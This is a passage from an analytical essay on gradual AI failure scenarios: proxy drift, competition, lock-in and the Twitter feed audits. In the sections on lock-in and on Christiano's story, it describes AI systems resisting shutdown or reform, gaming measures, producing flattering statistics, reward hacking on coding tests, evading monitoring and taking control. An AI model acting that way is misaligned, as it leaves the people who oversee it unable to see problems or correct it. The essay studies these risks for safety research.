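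This is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each earn 3 if both keep the meetings and 1 if both drop them. If only one company drops them, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. Each company does better by dropping the meetings whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. An adviser that perfectly served either board would have to recommend dropping them, unless it could find a way to bind the other company.

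Christiano and Kosoy expected aligned systems to look for one. Kosoy thought people could ask their first AI systems to design more cooperative ones, and that AI systems would have a reason to make themselves cooperative if there was even a small chance that others would too. Critch pointed to competition law as one obstacle to agreements between boards. Carl Shulman, a researcher who also joined the discussion, thought governments would step in, because well-aligned advisers would tell national leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. He thought the governments powerful enough to force a slowdown were few enough to bargain with each other.

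Shulman's argument seems strongest for Critch's ending, in which everyone dies. It is weaker for the gradual story, where the loss is harder to recognize and some leaders may like the result. Shulman thought it possible but unlikely that the United States and China would wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance of a race between cultures that ends in human extinction this century.

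Christiano also rejected Critch's description of the chief executive as highly aligned. He considered a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants a central example of misalignment. Another commenter suggested that the disagreement depended on how much human effort a check-in takes. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, the system would be only slightly misaligned, and competition would cause most of the harm by eliminating even those brief check-ins. If each check-in took a large part of the human effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description would be more accurate.

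### How much does it cost to look after people?

Even perfectly aligned companies could lose to rivals that pursue only growth if looking after people costs enough. Christiano thought the cost was tiny. He imagined that most of the economy saves 99% of its income while one investor saves 95% and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that the investor's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

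If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction saved, the fall is even smaller. The investor's share is multiplied by

10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69,

so it falls by only about a third. But if looking after people halved the investor's growth rate, which is the gap between 10% and 5% in the earlier illustration of selection, the share would fall to 1% of what it was.

Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people was small, but he thought that ignoring human values could give companies a substantial advantage early on. He described two cultures that both want to preserve those values. A subculture within one of them starts to put efficiency first, which makes that culture more productive. The other culture tolerates a similar subculture to keep up, and the two subcultures gradually take over. The AI systems serve the people in these subcultures well, but those people don't care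 about preserving humanity.

Christiano asked why such people would outcompete others who care about human flourishing but invest just as much. He also doubted that the two subcultures would cooperate, because an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with a Chinese one would lose business to American manufacturers that charged for theirs. Critch didn't give a concrete example that answered this, so his account leaves the size of the early advantage unexplained. Still, his account shows that the story doesn't need misaligned models if selection favours deployers who don't mind the result.

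Kosoy had raised another possibility, in which aligned models compete with misaligned ones that are already in use. Developers would then have to align their models with almost no loss of competitiveness, and she suspected that some loss was unavoidable. If so, aligned systems would need a substantial head start. In this scenario, competition is harmful because some of the models are misaligned, and even models that serve their deployers well may lose.

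Rohin Shah reviewed the Production Web and Christiano's April story together for his Alignment Newsletter. He thought that failed coordination and failed intent alignment each made the stories much more plausible, and that neither story would seem very plausible if either failure were removed or greatly reduced. Critch agreed, though neither he nor Shah offered a proof, and their judgement was about two pieces of fiction. Critch's agreement still narrows the dispute, since he wasn't claiming that competition would be enough with very well aligned models. He expected competition to stop companies from making their models that well aligned or keeping them that way.

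### Do small faults multiply?

Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against rounding a number very close to 1 up to 1. The rounding matters when the number is multiplied by itself many times, since 0.9999 to the millionth power is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ rather than 1. Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees, but thought even a single scale was too simple. Whether Critch's calculation applies here depends on what the 0.9999 measures.

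If 99.99% is the chance that a single decision is acceptable, then raising it to the millionth power gives the chance that a million independent decisions include no bad one. A company would make about 100 bad decisions in a million, which it could probably survive unless one of them was irreversible, such as starting a nuclear war. The gradual story doesn't require any single decision to be that bad.

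The number might instead be the fraction of its alignment that a system passes on each time it trains a successor. Multiplying then makes sense, and the loss builds up slowly, as the story requires. But a million generations is a lot. After 100 generations, 99% of the original alignment would remain, and losing half would take almost 7,000.

Both calculations also assume that nobody corrects anything along the way. Suppose each step adds 0.0001 to a system's misalignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and check-ins remove 1% of whatever has built up. Misalignment stops growing when

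0.01 × *e* = 0.0001,

which gives *e* = 0.01. It stays at 1% even after a million steps. If competition cuts the correction to 0.01% per step, misalignment heads toward 100%. The product therefore adds little to Critch's argument about check-ins. Small faults build up to a disaster if boards stop correcting them, and the amount of correction matters far more than the millionth power.

Critch acknowledged that systems close enough to perfect alignment might become more aligned over time, but he doubted that many would start close enough.

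### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over society even if every model does what its deployer asks. On its account, economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, think and take part. As AI replaces human labour and thought, that dependence weakens, and so do the controls people use deliberately, such as voting and choosing what to buy. A loss of influence in one area can cause losses in others, because economic power shapes culture and politics, which also shape the economy.

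In version B of the police example, the chief still needs officers. If they think the complaint system is unfair, some may help residents anyway, talk to a journalist or resign. A chief who runs the force with obedient models doesn't need anyone's agreement. Similarly, if most of the council's income comes from taxes on residents' wages, the council has a financial reason to keep them healthy and employed. That reason largely disappears if the money comes from automated businesses.

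This argument doesn't require institutions to outgrow one another. A police force with a fixed budget and no rivals could neglect residents because residents can no longer make things difficult for it. The argument is therefore broader than Critch's, but its outcome is somewhat different. The chief and the council still get what they want, so mainly everyone else loses influence. The people at the top lose control too only if something else happens, such as boards giving up their check-ins to keep up with competitors.

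Institutions also serve people for reasons other than needing their labour. Many countries support retired people whose labour nobody needs, because they can vote, they have legal rights, and other people care about them. The comparison is imperfect, since today's workers expect to retire and so have their own reasons to protect pensions. But anyone arguing that people will lose influence once their labour isn't needed would still have to show that these other sources of influence would fail too.

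Shulman's 2021 argument applies here too. If people's AI systems honestly served them, the systems could warn them about this loss of influence while they still had enough left to act. Someone replying more recently to a similar worry about competition assumed that alignment was solvable and concluded that coordination should then be fairly easy. The reply drew on AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 in which the leading American and Chinese AI systems design a joint successor whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty. But a treaty protects the interests of whoever negotiates it. If governments have already stopped needing their citizens, well-aligned AI systems could enforce an agreement that keeps the peace between states without restoring those citizens' influence.

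## Why the drift might not be corrected

Drift becomes loss of control only if people can't reverse it. A council that realises its complaint figures mean nothing can stop using them, and officers who remember how the force used to work can help rebuild it. Christiano says in his essay that such repairs eventually stop working, but he spends only a few sentences on why. Clarke looked for fuller reasons and listed five causes of *lock-in*, a state that people can't reverse even if they want to. He assumed that AI would already do much of the economy's work and that intent alignment would still be unsolved. Some of his causes would remain even if models did what their deployers asked.

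### Five causes of lock-in

*Short-term incentives* come first on Clarke's list. Companies use AI to pursue profits and politicians use it to pursue votes, and anyone who holds back loses ground to those who don't. The police chief who keeps a biased algorithm to protect his crime figures is in this position. All the chiefs might be better off if they gave up such algorithms together, but none of them gains by doing so first.

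*Regulatory capture* happens when people who profit from these systems weaken the rules that would limit them. Clarke points out that Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, while regulators were trying to introduce new rules. The figure shows how hard the company tried to influence the government, but not how much its lobbying achieved.

*Real ambiguity* about whether things are going badly makes it harder for people to act together. Defenders of the system can point to rising numbers, while critics may have only a vague sense that life isn't as good as it could be. The defenders might be right. As Clarke notes, pressure to publish does some harm to academic research, but plenty of important work still gets done and nobody has an obviously better system. He thinks a locked-in world could range from one where people slowly die out to one better than today's, where people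 corrected the proxies often enough to capture much of what they value. People in the early stages might not be able to tell which outcome was coming.

AI could add to the confusion without convincing anyone of a falsehood. Misinformation only has to split people's attention enough to stop them organising, a point Clarke credits to the researcher Shahar Avin.

*Dependency* makes it hard to stop using AI even after people agree that they should. Clarke asks what would happen if research showed that using electricity would make the future worse. He expects that people would modify the grid and try to discredit the research, but wouldn't give up electricity, because doing so would destabilise society. AI adds the problem of lost skills. If AI systems do most of the work of doctors and lawyers, societies will probably save money by closing medical and law schools, and then nobody will be able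 to take the work back.

The last cause is *opposition to taking influence back*. This includes AI systems that make everything look fine and ones that resist people who try to switch them off or change their goals.

### How quickly would people lose the skills?

Clarke's argument that skills would be lost relies on an analogy and a prediction about schools, not measurements. Simple arithmetic suggests that closing schools would erode skills slowly. Suppose doctors work for 40 years, their ages are evenly spread, and every medical school closes today. Three quarters of the doctors would still be working after 10 years, half after 20, and a quarter after 30, all of them within a decade of retirement. For the first 10 or 20 years, a country could reopen its schools and still have plenty of doctors to teach in them.

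In Christiano's 2021 story, the main changes happen in about three years. More than nine in ten of these doctors would still be working by then, so retirement can't explain lock-in at that speed. Working doctors might lose their skills through lack of practice, which could happen much faster than retirement. People could also come to depend on factories and financial systems that no human ever knew how to run, and then there would be no old skill to recover.

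The software company whose engineers doubled their pull requests gives a rough idea of how much work it would take to reverse the drift early on. To bring the share of pull requests that people review from 68% back to 89% at the new volume, people would have to review about 31% more of them (89/68 ≈ 1.31). To restore the old share that get a written comment from a human reviewer, people would have to comment on about 86% more. That is a lot of extra work, but a company could do it, or it could merge less code. These figures only cover the number of reviews and comments, so they don't show whether the reviewers still understand the code as well as they used to.

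### Which causes need a misbehaving model

| Cause | Would it work with obedient models? | Effect on correction |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Yes | Institutions keep using AI to raise poor proxies |
| Regulatory capture | Yes | Limits on AI fail or arrive late |
| Real ambiguity | Yes | People can't agree that they have a problem |
| Dependency and lost skills | Yes | Stopping becomes slow and costly |
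| Opposition through flattering statistics | Yes, if deployers want the statistics | The public doesn't see the problem |
| Opposition through active resistance | Only if deployers order it | Attempts at repair fail |

The first four causes require only working tools and people with ordinary motives. This gives some support to a worry Clarke raised in a footnote, that the story could happen even if someone solved intent alignment. He left that possibility for another time without arguing for it. His later short summary of the story, in *Sam Clarke's Shortform*, is about outer misalignment, since it describes increasingly capable AI systems trained on goals such as getting positive feedback from their operators.

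Causes that delay a repair don't necessarily prevent it. In his summary, Clarke says that dependency and opposition together turn a temporary delay into permanent lock-in. But later in the essay he groups dependency with the causes that only make repairs late and difficult, and says opposition would stop people from eventually making them despite the difficulty. Rohin Shah, reviewing the essay, also thought dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect lock-in. If dependency alone doesn't make the delay permanent, the case for lock-in depends heavily on opposition, the only cause on the list for which it matters much whether the models are obedient.

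An obedient model can easily produce flattering statistics. In version B of the police example, the chief asks for fewer complaints, and the force seems to the council to be improving. But the chief knows how he got the figures, because he approved each step, and if he asked the model whether residents were better off, it would tell him what it knew, so the truth is available inside the force. With outer-misaligned models, possibly nobody knows the truth, since even the chief can't tell whether residents are safe or only feel safe.

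Commenters on Clarke's essay disagreed about how easily outsiders could detect the drift. Clarke had written that people who tamper with measurements usually get caught, as they did with CompStat, because human institutions are fairly easy to understand, and that machine learning systems are harder to understand. Shah replied that machine learning systems are much easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing people one at a time might not make an institution more opaque, though replacing a whole institution with a single system probably would. Ofer, another commenter, thought even one replacement could make an institution harder to understand. You can ask a newspaper editor or the editor's colleagues why a story is on the front page, but it is much harder to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a particular post.

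Shah expected that AI systems would still mostly be replacing individuals while people could prevent the failure. By the time they replaced institutions, he thought, it would probably be far too late. Clarke accepted much of this but wondered whether an institution made of AI systems would keep a structure that people recognise. Human organisations start people at the bottom and promote them as they learn, which makes no sense if an AI chief executive can copy itself to do the intern's job. Shah doubted that copying would work like that but agreed that competition could favour structures that are harder to understand.

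Active resistance depends more on the models' goals. Clarke argues that AI systems pursuing a measure would have a reason to resist reform, because reform would worsen their results on that measure. How they resist depends on how far ahead they plan. A police system that only minimises complaints received by the end of the day might offer better protection to people who don't file one, but it wouldn't run a ten-year campaign to convince the public that complaining is pointless. A more general system might divide people's attention across different issues so that they can't organise, cut funding for research into AI that can pursue hard-to-measure goals, or undermine the leaders of a reform movement.

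Vanessa Kosoy didn't think people could count on AI systems staying narrow. She expected many people to build systems that plan far ahead in the real world, because anyone who wants money or power gains a lot from one. Each of them would benefit in the short term, but the later results would be terrible for everyone.

An obedient model would do none of this on its own initiative. The chief could tell it to write to councillors, discredit a critic and find legal grounds for delay, and he would probably do better than with human staff, some of whom might refuse. But that is regulatory capture with better tools. Unlike resistance by the AI itself, it can be ended by replacing the chief, because his successor can tell the same model to stop. The resistance lasts only as long as people who want it stay in charge, although their models may help them stay there for a long time.

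### Farming, New Zealand and the climate

Clarke offers three historical precedents, and they support different parts of the argument.

Climate change shows how far incentives, lobbying and ambiguity can delay a response. Power companies made more money by burning fossil fuels, and a company that stopped would have lost out to its competitors. Scientists reached a consensus on the human contribution only in the 1990s. By the time Clarke wrote, five oil companies had spent €251 million lobbying the European Union since 2010. Some of the damage is now irreversible because of the physics of the climate, but people can still change their energy policy, so the case is better evidence of delay than of lost control.

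Farming is the best precedent for lock-in through obedient tools, since crops don't resist people. Communities that farmed could support more people and overpower those that didn't. On the account Clarke follows, farmers had worse diets, more epidemics and harder physical work than hunter-gatherers for thousands of years, though he notes that researchers dispute some of the evidence, particularly on diet. After a few generations they couldn't go back, because there were too many of them to live by hunting and they had probably lost some of the skills. Short-term incentives had led to lasting dependency. But people still made the decisions in farming societies, even though they couldn't give up farming.

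New Zealand comes closer to Christiano's ending because a whole people lost much of its influence. In 1769 the Māori were the only people in New Zealand. The British offered guns and metal tools for land, and each tribe had good reason to accept, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. For a while, trade made the Māori richer. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money, according to Clarke. Once established, they broke agreements about how they would use the land, confiscated more land under an 1863 act, and fought wars. By 1872 the British had a large say in the country's future.

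Shah called the Māori case a surprisingly good fit, and it does illustrate gradual loss of control well. It fits obedient models less well. Short-term incentives and real ambiguity put the Māori in a weak position, but the British then kept them there. The British had never been trying to do what the Māori wanted. They were a rival group with their own aims, more like misaligned AI systems than like tools the chiefs controlled.

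Clarke says this kind of reasoning is far from decisive. He picked cases in which his causes did operate, and suggests looking for cases in which they didn't lead to lock-in. But he thinks AI could be worse than the precedents, because for the first time the economy might not need most people. *Gradual Disempowerment* later built its argument on the same possibility.

### Ngo's doubts and Christiano's replies

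In 2021 Ngo wrote that such exceptional claims needed far better evidence than half a blog post and Clarke's follow-up. He accepted that AI could do harm, but saw several reasons to think people would keep control.

He expected AI to improve people's ability to steer society, because new technology usually helps people more than it hurts them. Google's search engine mainly optimises things that are easy to measure, but it has still given people much better access to information. AI could also speed up research, make it easier to work across languages and give policymakers better data.

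Christiano didn't disagree with any of this, but he was concerned about relative influence. So far, only human reasoning has steered the future. If automated reasoning also steers it and gains as much from the new technology, people's share of the influence shrinks even as their lives improve. Ngo said that someone could have made the same complaint centuries ago about machines overtaking human strength. Christiano answered that physical power is about equally useful for any long-term goal, whereas automated reasoning may work better for some goals than others, especially ones that resemble what developers can measure in training.

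That reply works only if AI systems steer toward something their users don't want. If every model is obedient, automated reasoning doesn't push toward goals of its own, and influence moves between people. Deployers with measurable goals may gain at everyone else's expense, which could be very bad, but some people would still be directing what happens.

Ngo also expected people to stop uses of technology that are bad for humanity. He admitted that this was less reliable, since plenty of harmful uses continue, but he thought an unprecedented harm should bring unprecedented support for stopping it. Recent cases partly support his view. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and Amazon and Meta got rid of their token leaderboards. These problems were easy to see, and each harmed the finances or reputation of the company that could fix it. When a police force benefits from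 a misleading number at residents' expense, the problem is not easy to see, and the force that could fix it is not the one harmed.

When another commenter asked why people couldn't keep improving alignment and replace the bad systems later, Christiano said they might try and fail, mainly because everything would be changing so fast. He thought it quite plausible that nobody would invest massively in the problem until five to ten years before AI-driven growth became explosive. After that, people might be permanently unable to understand or affect what was happening, even though everything still looked fine to them.

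Clarke was less sure whether faster change makes correction easier or harder. He suggested that people might have taken climate change more seriously if it had happened faster. People ignore the warnings when change is too slow, but if it is too fast, the first warning may come too late to help. On balance he leaned toward thinking faster change is worse, because institutions move slowly even when they are alarmed.

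Ngo also doubted that competition would put much pressure on institutions. He wrote that he would have been happy if voters had started scrutinising laws at all, and that most public institutions seemed almost immune to over-optimisation. He argued that the largest technology companies had huge cash reserves, so they didn't need to take catastrophic risks to survive, and that governments could punish them if they did. He thought growth came mostly from innovation, which is hard to measure.

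Christiano disagreed strongly about how much competition there was but didn't think his argument depended on it, since AI would give an advantage to whoever had measurable goals even if competition stayed the same. Ngo replied that this holds only where success depends on someone looking at a measure, and that a company chasing revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one aiming for growth it can sustain. Christiano pointed out that long-term survival is easy to measure too, and that companies do well partly because their short-term measures lead naturally to their long-term ones.

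Both points seem right, and together they narrow the danger to institutions that can survive with a misleading measure. A company that has to survive will find out if its short-term measure was misleading, and so will its owners, but a council that counts complaints can go on for decades without finding out that the count is misleading.

The two also disagreed about what happens to a country that slows down. Ngo doubted that fear of falling behind would push countries into accepting serious harm, and wrote that the United States didn't seem very worried about China. Christiano thought this worry was quite high on the list of American policymakers' concerns, especially in defence. Ngo also argued that, however worried policymakers were, military advantage would probably come from a few key technologies, which a country could develop without reorganising its whole society around AI.

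Five years later, Ngo described something that looks a lot like the slide into dependency. *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (March 2026) argues that the short-term gains from efficiency are easy to count, but economics has trouble capturing the long-term value of *autonomy*, which he defines roughly as being able to survive and carry out your plans even when others turn hostile. In one of his examples, American companies moved manufacturing abroad because it was cheaper, until even most US military supply chains depended on China. He acknowledges the argument that such ties make war less likely, but thinks the United States gave up autonomy while China gained it.

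This required neither deception nor AI. It makes dependency without misbehaving models more believable than Ngo's earlier objections suggest, though a country can presumably rebuild its factories if it is willing to pay.

Finally, Ngo saw no reason why millions of AI systems pursuing simple goals should all push the same way, and he expected their efforts mostly to cancel out. If a million systems each push for or against a reform with equal force and choose at random, the typical imbalance is only about 1,000 systems, or 0.1% of the total. But random choice is a strong assumption. If 51% consistently push against the reform and 49% for it, the imbalance is 20,000 systems, always against the reform.

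Clarke's argument about resistance gives a reason why the systems' combined influence might lean in one direction. A police system and an advertising system have quite different goals, but both score worse if people switch them off. Their effects could therefore cancel out on most questions while both still push against being switched off. Obedient models don't share this incentive. Their deployers might, if they would all lose money by switching off AI, and correction would then again depend on how well other people can organise against them.

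### Would people use aligned AI to undo the damage?

In a comment on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman argued that the situation described in Part I couldn't last. He thought people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to build better aligned AI, and would largely reverse things like Facebook's manipulation of its users for clicks. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would lose nearly all control. He therefore expected people in any one centre of power either to keep control or to lose nearly all of it, though he could imagine AI systems taking over the United States and China while Japan kept control of its own AI systems.

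A commenter called SoerenMind objected to the first step because a somewhat misaligned system, asked to solve alignment, may aim at the wrong thing there too. The plan works if people can easily check the system's solutions, but in that case supervising AI was never going to be very hard. Christiano was fairly optimistic about an easier version of the problem. He thought most plausible ways of corrupting the sensors that people rely on would pass through intermediate stages, where a weaker AI could spot the signs. He expected this to fail eventually, but quite late.

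In another comment under *What failure looks like*, someone who appears from the comment's place in the discussion to be Rohin Shah questions the premise that human reasoning will fall behind. The essay seems to assume that people will reason about as well as they do now while AI improves. But they could also use AI to reason better, which would be a natural use of powerful systems. If that works, the commenter somewhat expected Part I to be solved by default.

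Whether AI assistants can help people correct the drift probably depends on how well AI handles goals that are hard to measure. If training makes AI much better at persuading people than at helping them find out what is true, as Christiano's essay suggests, people's assistants may not keep up with the systems used to persuade them, even if both kinds do exactly what their deployers ask.

Obedient models would make the police force's drift fairly easy to diagnose. A resident could show a model the complaint form, the letter stressing how rarely complaints succeed, and the address of the only station that takes appointments, then ask why complaints have fallen. The council could ask its own model to design a survey of people who gave up on complaining. But only the force has the chief's instructions to his model and the transcripts of its advice, and the model will keep them confidential if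 the chief tells it to.

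## What evidence and remedies at one level do for the other

A council that suspects its police force of drifting toward a proxy can ask for changes to the AI model or change how it judges the force. Readers of Christiano's story face a similar choice. Which remedy they would try first depends on what they think the story is about, and some have published mistaken readings of it.

### Two misreadings

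Before Christiano corrected him, Ngo took Part I to be about competition and narrow AI systems. He found that story hard to believe because he did not see how anyone could train a narrow system on whether a type of extortion leads to an arrest months later. He thought a police system that deliberately planned to suppress surveys would simply be a misaligned agent of the familiar kind. If Part I were about competition and narrow systems, easing competition would be most of the remedy and the motives of AI systems would hardly matter, whereas those motives are central on Christiano's reading.

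Part II of *What failure looks like* warns of systems that seek influence, which Dylan Matthews's 2019 article for Vox wrongly took to mean influence over people. He compared them to a startup that has to win over investors, and concluded that training would produce programs "extremely good at influencing people". Carl Shulman objected in the comments under the essay that the danger comes from selection. Systems that try to gain power and numbers tend to succeed, so they spread unless people weed them out. Christiano agreed, and said his choice of word had probably given people the wrong idea, since he counted controlling the military as a central example of influence. Someone who accepted Matthews's reading might try to protect the public from persuasion, which wouldn't stop a system that gained money or weapons without persuading anybody.

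Shulman also worried that readers would think no robot army ever appears. Christiano expected one fairly soon after people lost control, perhaps within about a year, but he didn't think it was the main problem in Part I. Developers can probably build systems that avoid killing people by training them to produce outcomes that look acceptable on video, but the videos will still look fine when things have gone badly wrong. A safety test that looks for violence could therefore find none in the world of Part I.

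Another commenter suggested that AI propaganda might make everyone effectively insane. Christiano classed this as a separate problem from intent alignment, while the commenter thought it looked like an extreme case of getting what you measure. The commenter also asked whether the category should change what anyone does. It seems it should, because better alignment won't stop propaganda that obedient models write at their deployers' request.

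### Does a news feed steer anyone?

People also disagree about where the fault lies in social media feeds. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an algorithm built to maximise clicks changes people's preferences to make them easier to predict, rather than just showing them what they already like to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage and calls the claim bold and surprising. According to Computing's *Social media*, Russell said in his BBC Reith Lectures that the algorithm learns to modify "the user's mind" to maximise its own reward.

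Christiano disagreed when Ngo suggested that Facebook's feed weakly steers the future toward political polarisation. He thought the feed would do so in a meaningful sense only if it chose posts for their long-term effect on polarisation, and that otherwise it steers the world about as much as a toaster does toward more toast.

Much depends on the period over which the algorithm counts clicks. Say a user clicks on calm posts half the time and stays the same. The user clicks on a first angry post only 40% of the time, but on later angry posts 70% of the time. Over ten visits, calm posts bring 5 clicks and angry posts bring

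0.4 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.7.

A model that maximises only the next click shows the calm post, but one that maximises clicks over all ten visits can learn to show the angry post, which changes the user in the way Russell fears.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm closer to the first kind. In April 2023, Twitter's model predicted ten types of engagement with each tweet, such as replying or lingering for two minutes. But platforms also run A/B tests on whole ranking algorithms to find those that keep users coming back. Christiano considered A/B testing much closer to steering, because at a larger scale and over longer periods it would push toward whatever the company selects for. A company could therefore select for changes in its users even if its model predicts only immediate engagement.

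### What the Twitter audit can tell apart

In February 2023, Milli and her colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each participant. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, and the researchers compared the two feeds on preregistered outcomes.

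The table gives the effect of Twitter's ranking in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings vary.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If anger followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average tweet in Twitter's ranked feed angrier than about 68% of those in the chronological feed. Political tweets in the ranked feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards, by 0.17 standard deviations.

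The researchers then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted, which is also an imperfect proxy. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It also reduced hostility toward the reader's own side and left hostility toward the other side about the same. A version that broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets had much less hostile content and did not increase exposure to the reader's own side.

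This audit compares feeds, so it can't distinguish a misbehaving model from a company's choice of target. Twitter's own tests had found that engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so the model apparently increased something the company measured. The simulated feed also suggests that the target matters a great deal. But nobody trained a model on the new target or tried a different model on the old one, so the audit can't show how much the model contributed.

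The study by Milli and colleagues can't test Russell's claim either, because it recorded each feed at one moment and his claim is about how users change. It cites experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on users' polarisation over periods of up to three months, but those experiments would have missed changes in what people post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes American politicians learning to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention, and argues that many of the harms come from design and human behaviour together.

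A newer study is clearer evidence that the target is to blame. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a survey of 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values. X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values than posts that matched them. Ziv Epstein, the study's first author, said platforms use engagement because it is easy to measure. Stanford HAI also claims that the feed drifts further from what people care about as the algorithm gets smarter. That would be strong evidence that a better model can make a bad target worse, but comparing two feeds for the same users doesn't show that the drift grows as the algorithm improves.

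Better targets for feeds exist. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested feeds ranked by the weights users put on different values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users could shape feeds that reflected the values they wanted, and these feeds differed substantially from engagement-based ones. Platforms may not adopt such a feed, though. Ofer pointed out in a comment on Clarke's essay that it would have to compete with systems built to increase profit or the time users spend.

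### What a finding at one level supports

The evidence from coding tests shows that training on a flawed measure can produce a model that satisfies the measure and fails at the task. The gradual story also needs institutions that gain from such measures and people who fail to correct them. METR would presumably have caught o3 cheating just as often in a world where every council carefully surveyed its residents. In terms of probability,

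new odds that correction fails = old odds × (chance of the finding if correction fails ÷ chance of the finding if it works).

If the two chances are equal, the finding shouldn't change anyone's estimate. For the same reason, a model that never cheated in METR's tests shouldn't reassure anyone about drift.

The two chances stop being equal when people rely on models to correct drift. If a council asks a model to find out whether residents have given up on complaining, and the model produces a convincing survey without contacting the right people, reward hacking has undermined the correction. How much the coding evidence matters for drift therefore depends on how much checking people hand over to models.

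Evidence about institutions has a similar limit. The software company that doubled its pull requests left far more code without human review, but this doesn't show that its coding tools cheated. When employees wasted tokens to climb a leaderboard, their models did what the employees asked. To find out whether a model misbehaves, someone has to compare what it did with what its developers or deployers wanted.

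### Matching remedies to mechanisms

| Remedy | Effect on reward hacking | Effect on proxy drift |
|---|---|---|
| Better scorers in training | Leave the model less to exploit | Help only if deployers want what the new scorer rewards |
| Training changes, such as inoculation prompting | Can limit the bad habits that hacking teaches | None directly |
| Several measures for each institution | Little | Make neglect costly, if the measures cover what matters |
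| Independent audits of outcomes | Can reveal hacks that got past the scorer | Show whether people are better off when the number improves |
| Liability for harm | Gives developers and deployers a reason to look for hacks | Helps where the law treats the harm as a wrong |
| Agreements between competitors | Give developers more time for testing | Reduce the penalty for holding back |

Adding measures can still leave residents worse off than they were at the start. In the earlier arithmetic, the police force's total value fell from 18 to 14.1 because the council measured only quick responses and solved crimes. If the council also measured fair treatment, the force would end with about 5.8 on each of the three and nothing on prevention, for a total of 17.3. That is much better than 14.1 but still below 18. To avoid the remaining loss, the council would have to measure prevention too, which is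 difficult because crimes that never happened are hard to count.

Liability is probably easier to establish in version A than in version B. A resident who missed a deadline because the model gave the wrong date can show a court the letter. A resident who gave up because the form was long and the station far away has much less evidence, and the chief may have broken no law. Damages also have to be larger to deter the force when few people sue. If one harmed resident in ten wins a case, damages have to be ten times the harm before the force bears the full cost.

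Agreements suit the problem that Clarke describes, in which a police chief who is the only one to drop a biased algorithm risks worse crime figures and a damaged career. In the example of two companies deciding whether to keep their board meetings, a company gained 1 by dropping them whatever the other did, so any penalty above 1 would make keeping them the better choice. But someone has to detect violations and collect the penalty, and an agreement can't fix a hack that nobody has noticed.

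Sometimes a fix at one level does nothing at the other. When Meta's leaderboard came down, employees lost a reason to waste tokens. But this changed no model's parameters, so a coding model that had learned to cheat on tests would have kept doing it.

Fixing one problem can also make the other worse. In the police example, residents were best off partway through, when their total was 20 and the force hadn't yet pushed its number as far as it would go. A model that cheats may keep the force at that point, because officers don't trust it with much. If developers stop the cheating, the force can use the more obedient model for everything, and residents' total falls to 14.1.

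Clarke's version of the story assumes roughly that developers have made enough progress on alignment to deploy powerful systems that pursue easily measured goals, but not enough for goals that are hard to measure. The story therefore depends on partial success. Keeping models unreliable for that reason would be a mistake, since their cheating does harm of its own, and an obedient model would work just as hard for a council that wanted the truth. But developers who make models more obedient can't assume that society will drift less.

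Damage can also spread the other way. If the council replaces complaint counts with a good survey, developers may start training on predictions of its results, and the police model may learn to exploit the new measure too.

### What the Illinois law covers

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the third US state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require yearly independent audits.

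The act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its requirements apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. From 2028, these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and the company can't make the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result.

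The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon, such as a biological weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

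Some reward hacking could fall under these rules. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such deception and the behavior shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Ordinary cheating on a programming task would rarely qualify.

Proxy drift has almost no chance of qualifying. If 1,000 police forces each caused $2 million of harm by discouraging complaints, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would approach the threshold. Most of the harm also wouldn't be damage to property. The act puts no duties on a force that deploys a model, and even a force that trained its own large model wouldn't be covered, because the act defines developers as individuals and nongovernmental organisations.

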